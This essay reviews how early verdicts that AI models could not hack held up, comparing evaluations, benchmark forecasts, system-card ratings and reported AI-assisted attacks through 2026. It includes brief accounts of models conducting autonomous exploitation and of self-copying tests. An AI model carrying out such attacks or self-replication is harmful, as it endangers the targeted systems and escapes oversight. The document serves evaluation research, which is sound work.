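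Models released since OpenAI's 2023 verdict on GPT-4 have overtaken existing tools at finding flaws, but the attackers that the NCSC described in November 2026 were still using existing tools against existing weaknesses, with a model to operate them. If applied to current models, the verdict would still fit most of what the NCSC has seen as a claim about what kinds of attack are possible, but it would be wrong about how many attacks one person can run and how cheaply. The 2021 statement that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to developing malware would also be wrong if applied to current models.

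Even on this generous reading, the claims that models could not complete a long attack no longer hold. They were still reasonably accurate in late 2025, when the spies who used Anthropic's model had to choose the targets and check the results, but not after the Hugging Face break-in.

One verdict from the period was directly about harm. In early 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods, and that attackers of every type were already using it to some degree. It was right about the methods and about who was using AI. It is still hard to say whether it was right about volume and impact, because nobody has separated AI's contribution from everything else that changes the number of attacks. In a later assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC considered it highly likely that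 AI tools would give more groups the ability to break into networks. The FBI's 2026 warning fits that forecast.

Two kinds of evidence would help answer the remaining questions. One is tests on a simulated network where a security team responds to alarms, which would show how often the best models get caught and whether they can adapt. The other is a consistent record of all serious incidents and their cost, in which investigators note whether AI played a part and how they know. A count of AI-assisted attacks can't answer these questions alone, even if it rises quickly.

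Open-weight models may provide something close to an experiment on what limits attackers. If the NCSC is right that these models will match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, attackers will have that ability without safeguards or vetting. If a lack of technical skill has been holding attackers back, serious incidents should rise soon afterwards, with the steepest rise in those caused by groups that never had experts. If other steps in an attack are the obstacle, the effect should be small. Either result will be open to argument, because defenders will have the same models and will have spent months patching flaws found with the closed ones.

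## Whether the change could have been foreseen

OpenAI's researchers warned in 2021 and 2022 that the risks would grow as models improved, but they gave no dates. Few people before 2025 forecast when models would gain a particular hacking ability, though such forecasts are much more useful and easier to check. Those who did were mostly right that models would improve, but most expected it to take longer than it did.

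### A dated forecast from 2023

Over two days at a research hackathon, Kran, Balesni and colleagues tested how far GPT-4 could help people attack software (*GPT-4 May Accelerate Finding and Exploiting Novel Security Vulnerabilities*, 2023). They found that it made reverse engineering much faster but was not yet suited to working alone. They wrote that such advances could let language models discover new vulnerabilities autonomously within one to three years.

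That gave a window from 2024 to 2026, and the forecast came true within it. Autonomous systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found one real, unplanted flaw in August 2024 and 18 a year later. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws with almost no prompting.

Two days of testing is thin evidence for a three-year forecast, and "could" is hard to prove wrong, so Kran and colleagues were probably partly lucky. Still, they said what the model could not do and roughly when its successors might be able to do it, which OpenAI did not do in its GPT-4 verdict of the same year. They also thought that testers would need a good scaffold to find the limit of a model's ability, and later retests of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o confirmed this.

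Professional forecasters underestimated AI progress in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a large tournament on existential risks, in which people predicted results on four AI benchmarks. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave the results that later occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field gave them 24.6%. None of the four benchmarks measured hacking, but a company that had asked either group how long its verdict would last would probably have received too long an estimate.

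### Forecasts of Cybench scores

The best-documented forecasts about hacking are of scores on Cybench, the public set of 40 challenges. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, asking them to predict the best scores on five AI benchmarks, including Cybench, at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the predictions with the results.

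At about the same time, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made a statistical forecast in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and then used the rating to predict benchmark scores. They made one forecast for models in a simple scaffold and a higher one based on the best published scores.

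The table gives the median survey forecast and the researchers' higher forecast for January 2026. For RE-Bench they made only the lower one.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Survey forecast | Statistical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
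| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | none | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | none | 40.7% |

The survey's forecast was furthest off on Cybench, where respondents underestimated progress in hacking by 20 percentage points. The respondents were not generally pessimistic about AI. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and they overestimated progress in fixing software. The statistical forecast also overestimated progress in fixing software and underestimated progress in hacking.

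The organisers had also given respondents an out-of-date starting point. They said the best score was 35%, because they did not know that the American government's institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, which from the correct figure would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents had volunteered and found two likely reasons for the rest. Some respondents cited the benchmark's difficulty and did not extrapolate from past scores. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that looked good at hacking would bring them more scrutiny. This second group may have judged the models' ability fairly well but misjudged how developers would behave.

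It is possible to estimate how far ahead of the statistical forecast the models were. The method assumes that a score *p* follows an S-shaped curve over time, so that the quantity

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

rises in a straight line. The higher forecast has Cybench at 66% in January 2026 and 90% around December, which takes this quantity from 0.66 to 2.20, or about 0.14 a month. At 82% it is 1.52. The forecast would therefore have reached 82% in about July 2026, eight months after a model really did. This is a rough figure, because Pimpale and colleagues were very unsure when models would reach 90%. Their 95% interval ran from April 2026 to April 2029.

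Weak testing may have contributed to the miss. The forecasts with simple and with better scaffolds were 33 points apart on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 apart on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into getting good Cybench scores. If so, the early scores understated what models could do, and anyone extrapolating from them started too low.

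Some individuals did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* names three of the project's staff who ranked 10th, 16th and 41st among about 400 respondents and did particularly well on Cybench. The project helped run the survey, and it named only those who agreed to be named. On their worst questions, all three had expected faster progress than occurred. People who expect fast progress everywhere will seem most accurate in the areas where progress is fastest, so the three forecasters' success on Cybench does not show that they knew something particular about hacking.

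Nine forecasters on the Metaculus question *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* ended with an estimate of 82.6%, which was almost exactly right. But Metaculus forecasters can revise their estimates as new scores come out, so an accurate final estimate is not evidence that anyone foresaw the result.

### The arrival of reasoning models

These forecasts came just as developers were changing how they improved their models. Until 2024, most gains came from training larger models on more text. OpenAI's o1 models, first released in September 2024, were trained to reason at length before answering. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curves almost entirely to the older kind of model, and they warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because of the newer kind.

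Scores on OpenAI's professional-level CTF challenges rose abruptly. GPT-4o solved 1% of them in August 2024. According to Binksmith and colleagues, o1 scored 23%, o3 58% and the research agent Deep Research 70%. OpenAI may have changed the challenges or the number of attempts between tests, but that is unlikely to account for a rise from 1% to 70% in about six months.

An outsider reading the GPT-4o card in August 2024 had little reason to expect the change. OpenAI was better placed to foresee it, because it released o1-preview the following month and was presumably already testing it. The company had no obligation to discuss an unreleased model in a card about GPT-4o, but readers needed that information to judge how long the low rating would be a useful guide to OpenAI's models.

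### RAND's two studies

Verdicts published since 2025 have not clearly lasted longer than earlier ones. One came from RAND, an American research institute, which tested whether chatbots helped people solve CTF challenges. The participants were novices and more technical people, some with a background in security. They had up to eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. RAND found no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study and reports a second one.

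The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process had stalled.

RAND's second study used newer models, but it also had a different setup. In the first study, a person had to understand the chatbot's advice, carry it out and report back what happened, whereas the agent in the second ran commands and received the results directly. RAND also changed what it measured, from how much AI improved people's performance to whether an agent could do the work.

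| | Models of August 2025 | Models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person using a chatbot | No significant uplift; harder challenges almost never solved | Not reported |
| Agent working almost alone | Not reported | Every challenge solved |

Without results for the other two combinations, nobody can say how much of the change came from the models and how much from the agent. If the August 2025 models had solved most of the challenges when run in Claude Code, the first study would mainly have shown that having a person relay messages is a poor way to use a model. Such agents were already available. Anthropic caught a group using its coding agent for espionage in September 2025, a month after the date of the chatbots in RAND's study.

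The first verdict was therefore probably true of people using chatbots, but it was a poor guide to what the same people might have done with an agent. Daniel Kang had made a similar complaint about the developers' tests in 2024. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't show that the uplift was zero, because a study may have too few participants to detect a modest effect.

The second study's time and cost figures are slightly too low, because one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind on the target. Sperisen and colleagues noticed this and saw it as a finding in its own right, since it suggests that an agent could exploit a real break-in that the victim had only partly cleaned up.

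The researchers also thought it reasonable to assume that unskilled people could exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". They had run the agent themselves, so they did not show that a novice could, though their simple instructions make it plausible. Five months later the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks that used AI tools against familiar weaknesses. This fits the forecast, but the NCSC did not report how skilled the attackers were.

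### AISI's changing estimates

The pace also surprised AISI, which has tested more models than any outside forecaster. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes, based on an 80% success rate. The table shows what each doubling time implies for a model starting at 16 minutes.

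| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 45 minutes | 8-fold | 2.1 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 94 minutes | 34-fold | 9.2 hours |

The faster estimate gives a horizon about twice as long as the slower one after one year, and more than four times as long after two. A government that planned in November 2025 for models able to do two-hour tasks would have found three months later that it needed to plan for tasks that take a long working day.

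Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Even under AISI's tight token limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. It always solved the sixth when AISI lifted the limit. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

This will be hard to find out with the same tasks. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, which is too short to show where the best models start to fail, so the upper ends of AISI's estimates for them are very uncertain. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

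The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months around AISI's February figure shows only how much the estimate depends on individual past models. It is not a margin of error for future progress, and AISI says the curve is not a prediction. METR's separate figures for software tasks give some reason not to assume a dramatic new trend, since including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4.0.

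AISI also misjudged how long its hardest range, Zero Energy, would go unsolved. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI tested them. According to Constantin, Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". He did not say how much longer, so the expectation can't be scored precisely. It was understandable, since GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, failed every attempt.

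Building the range took five months. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, models can handle tasks about twice as long after that time, so testers who want a range to last must design it for models well beyond the best ones they have. AISI describes the result as a sign of rapid progress since April.

### OpenAI's ratings since GPT-4o

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings went from the lowest level to the highest in about two years.

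| Date | Model | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Low |
| February 2025 | Deep Research | Medium |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical |

The ratings are not all on one scale, because OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had given a 60% chance that the cyber rating would rise from Low to Medium during 2025, and it did so within the first few months. (Binksmith and colleagues describe an earlier model, o1-preview, as already rated Medium, but this seems to be a slip. Epoch AI gives the starting level as Low, and otherwise the question would have had its answer before the survey opened.)

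In 2023, OpenAI gave a reassuring verdict on GPT-4 based on a handful of experts' failures. By 2026, it was treating its own uncertainty as a reason for caution. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the coding model reached the High threshold, but it applied the safeguards for High models anyway because it could not rule that out.

OpenAI based the decision on three tests, each of a skill it had found in every severe cyber incident it studied. Professional-level CTFs tested the discovery of advanced exploits, a cyber range tested whole attacks, and CVE-Bench tested consistency. A model must pass all three to count as High, but OpenAI does not regard passing as proof, partly because its range has no defenders. Earlier models had failed at least one test, and GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous coding model, had not been consistent enough.

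GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex performed almost equally on two of the tests. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on the CTFs, and it scored 90% on CVE-Bench against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. Such small differences don't make the new rating wrong, since a threshold has to fall somewhere, but it would have been a mistake to read the verdict on GPT-5.2-Codex as meaning that it was far from High.

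OpenAI had also fixed some weaknesses of its early tests. It gave the model up to 12 scored attempts at each CTF and dropped challenges that a solver could finish by copying a textbook example. In the card's biology section, OpenAI says it counts a refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals cannot make the model look less capable. It has stopped reporting results on school and college CTFs, so later models can no longer be compared with GPT-4o, which failed badly at the college level.

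Later demonstrations of greater ability proved the early verdicts wrong, but they would only confirm a precautionary rating. Such a rating can still be too high. If GPT-5.3-Codex was less capable than it was rated, OpenAI restricted security professionals who might have made good use of it.

The next rise in classification, to Critical, rested on firmer evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, seven months after the card for GPT-5.3-Codex. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. Because the model did these things, no later test can show that it was unable to do them.

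In 2025, Google judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below its threshold for cyber ability but began its response plan anyway. This verdict was more useful than most of the early negative ones because readers could see that Google did not expect it to hold for long.

### Beam's "clearly bounded" ability

Negative verdicts still appear. In November 2026 Reflection described its first open-weight model, Beam, as "competent but clearly bounded" at carrying out attacks autonomously. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives far more support for this than OpenAI gave for its verdict on GPT-4. Beam attempted 50 private challenges from Irregular, including ten long scenarios, with up to 1,000 commands for each. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones and a few of the 14 hard ones, but failed the only expert one.

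Reflection admits that a better scaffold could raise these scores materially, but argues that the description would still hold because scores drop so much from medium to hard challenges. That is a fair argument about the general pattern, but the test may still have understated Beam's ability. Beam missed five easy challenges, while most of the open-weight models in the comparison solved all or nearly all of them, yet it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. A model that was simply weak would be unlikely to produce these results. The scaffold may have caused the failures on easy challenges, or Beam may have refused to attempt them, since Reflection had trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests.

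The result on the expert challenge is very weak evidence, because a model that could solve 60% of such challenges would still fail a single one 40% of the time. Reflection nevertheless concluded that expert-level challenges were "essentially out of reach" for the models it compared, even though one of those models had solved the expert challenge.

Reflection also gave Beam a formal cyber rating of "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially change the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The rating may well hold up longer than the statement about Beam's ability, but only because it is relative. Even if every open-weight model could take over a company's network, a new model no better than the rest could still be rated "Limited".

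Because Beam's weights are open, attackers can train it further for hacking, which makes a verdict on its ability riskier. Researchers will also be able to check the verdict by retesting exactly the same model years from now, which they often cannot do with the models judged in the early verdicts.

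## What separated the verdicts that lasted from those that did not

The table shows how eight of the early verdicts measure up against the three standards. "Cannot be judged" means nobody has published the scores or the retest that would settle the question.

| Verdict | True as tested | True of the model | Still true of later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, 2022: Codex not ready for reverse engineering | Yes; 53% correct, with many true-or-false questions | Cannot be judged; no retest | Probably not; the agent that Turtayev and colleagues built in 2024 solved 25 of 26 school-level reverse engineering challenges |
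| OpenAI, 2023: GPT-4 no better than existing tools at exploitation, and worse at finding new flaws | Cannot be judged; no tasks or scores published | Doubtful on exploitation; nobody has made a fair comparison | No; AI analysers found problems in curl that its existing tools had missed |
| ARC, 2023: GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself | Probably; some tasks published, but no scores | Probably; AISI later found that the best model of early 2023 failed nearly all of a simplified set | Doubtful; two models passed 60% on that set by summer 2025 |
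| *Gemini*, 2023–24: Gemini 1.0 struggled with longer challenges | Probably; no scores published | Cannot be judged; no retest | No; newer models have finished whole cyber ranges |
| *CyberSecEval 2*, April 2024: models not likely to disrupt attack and defence | Yes; Google's researchers got similar low scores | Scores no, conclusion apparently yes | Doubtful; newer models build working exploits for real software |
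| AISI, May 2024: five models struggled with university-level problems | Yes | Cannot be judged; the models are anonymous | Almost certainly not, though AISI now grades tasks differently |
| *GPT-4o System Card*, August 2024: cyber risk low | Yes | Rating apparently yes; school-level score probably too low | No; OpenAI has since rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and GPT-6 Astra Critical |
| American and British institutes, November 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed every practitioner-level task | Yes | Cannot be judged; no retest | No; Mythos Preview solved most expert-level tasks |

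None of the eight clearly passes the last standard. Models improved so much that both careful and careless verdicts went out of date, so the way people wrote them can't explain why some are still true. It might explain how long they took to go out of date, or whether they were ever true of the model.

The entry for Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* is the hardest to settle because people can argue about what counts as disruption. *ExploitGym*, a test of exploit building, reports that with safeguards off, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the test's vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 for 120. The paper still describes exploitation as challenging for models.

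### The four verdicts that someone can check

Half of the verdicts are excluded from the comparison under the second standard because they have not been retested. AISI's is unusual among them because AISI described its tests carefully but withheld the models' names, so outsiders cannot repeat the work on the same models. AISI did give each developer the detailed findings. The next table compares the remaining four verdicts.

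| Feature | GPT-4, hacking | GPT-4, self-copying | Meta | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True of the model? | Doubtful | Probably | Scores no, conclusion apparently yes | Rating apparently yes |
| Subject of the claim | GPT-4 | Early versions of GPT-4 | Language models in general | GPT-4o |
| Test conditions | Barely described | In outline | Published with the code | Main ones published |
| Scores | None | None | With some partial credit | Pass or fail, by level |
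| Compared with | Existing tools | A fixed goal | Fixed tasks | OpenAI's risk threshold |
| What would change it | Not stated | Two further experiments | Reliable success on the test | Reaching the threshold, with no score given |

A verdict could be wrong even when the testers published their conditions. Meta published its programs and code, but its score for GPT-4 Turbo was still badly misleading. Google's researchers could find the fault only because Meta had published that material. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4's hacking ability may have had a similar fault, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. A simple count of overturned verdicts would therefore make the most open testers look the worst.

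Naming a model limits how far a claim can go wrong later, but it did not guarantee accuracy. OpenAI named GPT-4 and still probably understated its abilities. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models on 228 pieces of code and found inconsistent answers and faulty reasoning. Its title is about language models in general, so one sufficiently good model is enough to make it false. The title is hard to defend now that 41 of the 45 claims Anthropic's scanner sent to curl have turned out to be real problems, though the "(Yet?)" wisely allowed for change.

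Scores that show near misses should give some warning that a verdict may not last. When Turtayev and colleagues read the logs of their first tests, they saw that agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. A pass-or-fail score treats such a run the same as one in which the model had no idea what to do. Turtayev and colleagues also cite a Google DeepMind finding that agents often knew the right action but did not rank it first, which suggests that extra attempts would help.

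Partial credit does not make up for a poor test. Meta gave half marks for getting partway through its buffer overflow problems, and GPT-4 Turbo still scored close to zero. Cybench counted completed steps in 2024, and *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) proposes partial credit for agents in realistic CTF environments. Partial credit seems worth giving, mainly because it shows how far a model is from succeeding.

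### Limits that testers could remove

Verdicts that rested on something a tester could change went out of date fastest. *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a set of tests from Meta (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, July 2024), reported no evidence that AI outperformed traditional tools at finding and exploiting flaws in programs of realistic size. It gave three reasons: models reasoned poorly about programs, real programs were too complex to fit in the context window, and the work needed feedback from analysis tools, which it considered beyond the models of the time.

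A month earlier, Google's researchers had published a system that gave models such feedback. Wan and colleagues cited it as a way to get better results, but they left tools for future work and again tested each model without them. Their statement about the evidence may well have been right that July. The third reason was already weak, and by the end of the year Big Sleep had used tools to find a real flaw in SQLite.

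The finding that models struggled with long tasks lasted much longer. Google and AISI both reported it in spring 2024, and it still seemed to hold at the end of 2025. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026. The testers in 2024 had already given the models the obvious help, including a command line, so the failures were more likely to come from a weakness of the models themselves.

How badly a model failed probably mattered as well. In Google's retest, GPT-3.5 Turbo got the same tools as GPT-4 Turbo and hardly improved. GPT-4o solved almost nothing above school level in ten attempts per task, and it later got stuck early on AISI's range. Later testers are less likely to overturn a verdict if the model failed by a wide margin despite having tools and repeated tries. The margin of failure fits the cases better than any feature of the verdicts' wording, but there are very few cases.

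Defenders care how a model compares with existing tools, but the comparison needs a fair baseline. OpenAI did not name the tools it was comparing GPT-4 with, and the scanners in the Illinois study could not exploit anything on their own. Verdicts based on fixed tasks are easier to check later, but success on those tasks may mean little, as Meta's own criterion for a breakthrough shows.

### "Not shown" and "cannot"

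Meta's July 2024 paper also contains an example of a weak result turning into a firm one. Wan and colleagues asked 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, to spend an hour on one hacking challenge without a language model and then an hour on a similar one with Llama 3 405B. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases and the experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

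Wan and colleagues acknowledged that results varied so much between people that their study could detect only large effects. They also listed reasons to distrust the comparison, some of which could have biased it in opposite directions. People always used the model second, so they may have learned from the first stage, but some had less time because the session ran into their meetings. The results therefore could not show whether the model helped novices a little or a fair amount. Yet they called the uplift "negligible" for both groups, a claim about its size that the study could not support.

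The security researcher Chris Rohlf wrote in the title of his critique of the Illinois study that agents "can not" exploit one-day vulnerabilities autonomously. His best argument was only that GPT-4 had probably found published exploits online. That argument is still a good objection to the study, but the title is no longer true, because Mythos Preview has built exploits from Firefox patches without human help.

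### Meta and the British institute, spring 2024

Meta published its results on 18 April 2024. AISI published its own in May but ran its tests in April, according to its *Fourth progress report*. A month of progress in AI therefore can't explain why the two verdicts fared differently.

Meta and AISI gave the models very different amounts of help. Meta used each model's default settings, gave them no tools, and averaged the scores over several queries. AISI gave its models tools and three attempts at each problem. The same model was bound to score lower in Meta's set-up, even on equally hard problems.

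Meta drew a broader conclusion than AISI did, from a weaker test. It generalised from small, artificial programs to the prospects for attack and defence in the real world, while AISI's main cyber finding hardly went beyond its own challenges. AISI's verdict should therefore have held up better, and it probably has as a description of what models could do with ordinary tools.

But Meta's conclusion also seems to have been right about the models of the day, even though its test missed most of what GPT-4 Turbo could do, so a correct conclusion is weak evidence that the test behind it was good.

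In *CyberSecEval 2*, Meta noted that models with better general coding ability scored higher, and it expected scores to keep rising. It also wrote that reliable success on the tests would indicate "a significant breakthrough" in exploitation. Two months later, GPT-4 Turbo had a perfect score on one part of the tests, and the people who had achieved it called their work rather basic. Unlike most others, Meta had said in advance what would change its mind, but it had set the threshold too low.

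AISI was not always careful, either. In the agents section of its report, it tested only two models on long software tasks and concluded that "no current models" could handle them. According to a footnote, some runs reached early milestones, but AISI did not publish how far they got.

### Two parts of the GPT-4 card

In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 system card gave a firm verdict on hacking and a tentative one on self-copying, and the tentative one has held up better. OpenAI attached no conditions to the hacking verdict, but it called ARC's self-copying experiments preliminary because ARC had not yet tested the final version or fine-tuned the model itself. The card's introduction is more cautious still, describing the model as "probably not yet capable" of copying itself.

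The first of ARC's two conditions should have applied to the hacking tests as well. OpenAI wrote that its outside experts had worked with early versions of GPT-4 and with forerunners of the released model, but it did not say which the security experts had used. One of its two reasons for doubting GPT-4's value in hacking was the limited context window, and OpenAI said the final version had a longer window than the versions ARC tested. That limitation may therefore have eased before the system card came out.

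Leaving out the second condition is easier to excuse. OpenAI had excluded custom fine-tuning from the scope of the card, and a criminal using GPT-4 through OpenAI's service that March would not have had a specially trained version. The company also warned that its expert testing was not comprehensive, but that warning is elsewhere in the card, so anyone who quotes only the paragraph on hacking will miss it.

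Judging by AISI's later tests, ARC's verdict would probably have been right even if ARC had dropped the caveats and written "cannot". The caveats were useful because they showed readers what evidence was missing, so readers could judge how much to rely on the result.

### How readers changed the claims

AISI's May 2024 results included a short, clear sentence that several journalists kept in their reports. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) quoted it in full. Holyrood's *AI chatbots highly vulnerable to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds* kept the detail that the models struggled with challenges for university students.

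Other articles changed the meaning of AISI's results, in different directions. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* put the results under a heading that called language models "Limited Tools for Cyber-Attackers", and inferred that they were probably of little help to attackers. AISI had not tested whether the models helped anyone, because no people took part in its hacking challenges. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* made the models sound more capable, reporting that they could complete "basic to intermediary" challenges, which AISI had called simple.

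Headlines also distorted the Illinois study. IBM's *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities* generalized from 13 successes on 15 chosen flaws to all one-day vulnerabilities, and omitted that GPT-4 had a description of each flaw. ITPro's "overhyped" headline understated the findings.

Specialists also overstated early verdicts. Glazunov and Brand, who ran Google's retest, began their article by accurately quoting Meta's conclusion that models were unlikely to disrupt attack and defence. Later they paraphrased it as the much stronger claim that models were "simply incapable" of vulnerability research with any effectiveness. Turtayev and colleagues cited Meta and OpenAI as having suggested that leading models "cannot do cybersecurity", but OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o solved 19% of school-level challenges.

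A researcher who has just raised a score has some reason to remember the earlier verdict as more sweeping than it was. So some of the "cannot hack" verdicts people now mock were partly created by later readers who exaggerated the originals. These examples don't show how common such exaggeration was, and at least two of the outlets covering AISI avoided it.

### Selection, small numbers and hindsight

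Confident verdicts that AI could not hack are more likely to be remembered and written about if they turned out to be wrong. The eight verdicts here come from well-known developers, institutes and researchers, whose mistakes attract attention. The retests are selective too. Google's researchers and Palisade both set out to get better performance from the models than earlier testers had. A team that tried the same and got the same low score would have had little to publish, so the published retests probably exaggerate how often early tests missed something.

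Four verdicts are also far too few to identify a cause. Suppose each verdict simply counts as true or false of its model, and that a feature is present or absent in each by the toss of a coin. A feature has 16 possible patterns across four verdicts, and two of them would match the outcomes perfectly, one directly and one in reverse. The chance of a perfect match is therefore 1 in 8 for a single feature. With seven unrelated features, the chance that at least one matches is

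1 − (7/8)^7 ≈ 0.61.

Anyone who searches through seven features will more likely than not find one that seems to explain everything, even if none of them matters. The real verdicts also don't divide neatly into true and false, so whoever sorts them has more freedom to find a pattern.

Hindsight most affects judgments about which limits were removable. A short context window looks obviously temporary now that developers have lengthened it, while weakness at long tasks looks more deep-seated because it lasted about two years. A reader in 2023 might reasonably have guessed the reverse. If progress had stalled in 2024, most of these verdicts would still be true, and people would be studying them as examples of good forecasting.

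### Verdicts that last by saying little

A verdict can also survive because nobody could show it to be wrong. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) criticise Meta for summarising its tests of whether Llama 3.1 helps with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in one sentence, which reported no "meaningful uplift". Meta did not explain what would have counted as meaningful, or whether the tested version still refused requests. Bowen and colleagues also found that models supposedly running "without guardrails" in Meta's hacking tests kept refusing requests.

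Verdicts can also last because they are very narrow. *ZeroDayBench* reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 are "not yet capable" of finding and patching its 22 new critical vulnerabilities on their own. As a record of three named models on one test, this can stay true forever. But a company cannot use it to predict what next year's models can do to its software, or even what these three could do with a better scaffold.

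Google's verdict on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash was more useful because it showed what the model could already do and how models failed, although it was likely to become outdated sooner. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) concluded that the model "currently lacks" the ability to give attackers a breakthrough. It reported that the model had solved 11 of 50 private challenges: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. Models often failed because they made simple command errors or repeated small variations of an approach that wasn't working, and some of these mistakes looked fixable.

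A few months later, in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google named the latest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro covered by its verdict. Because the model's ability to help with cyberattacks had risen significantly, Google also planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.
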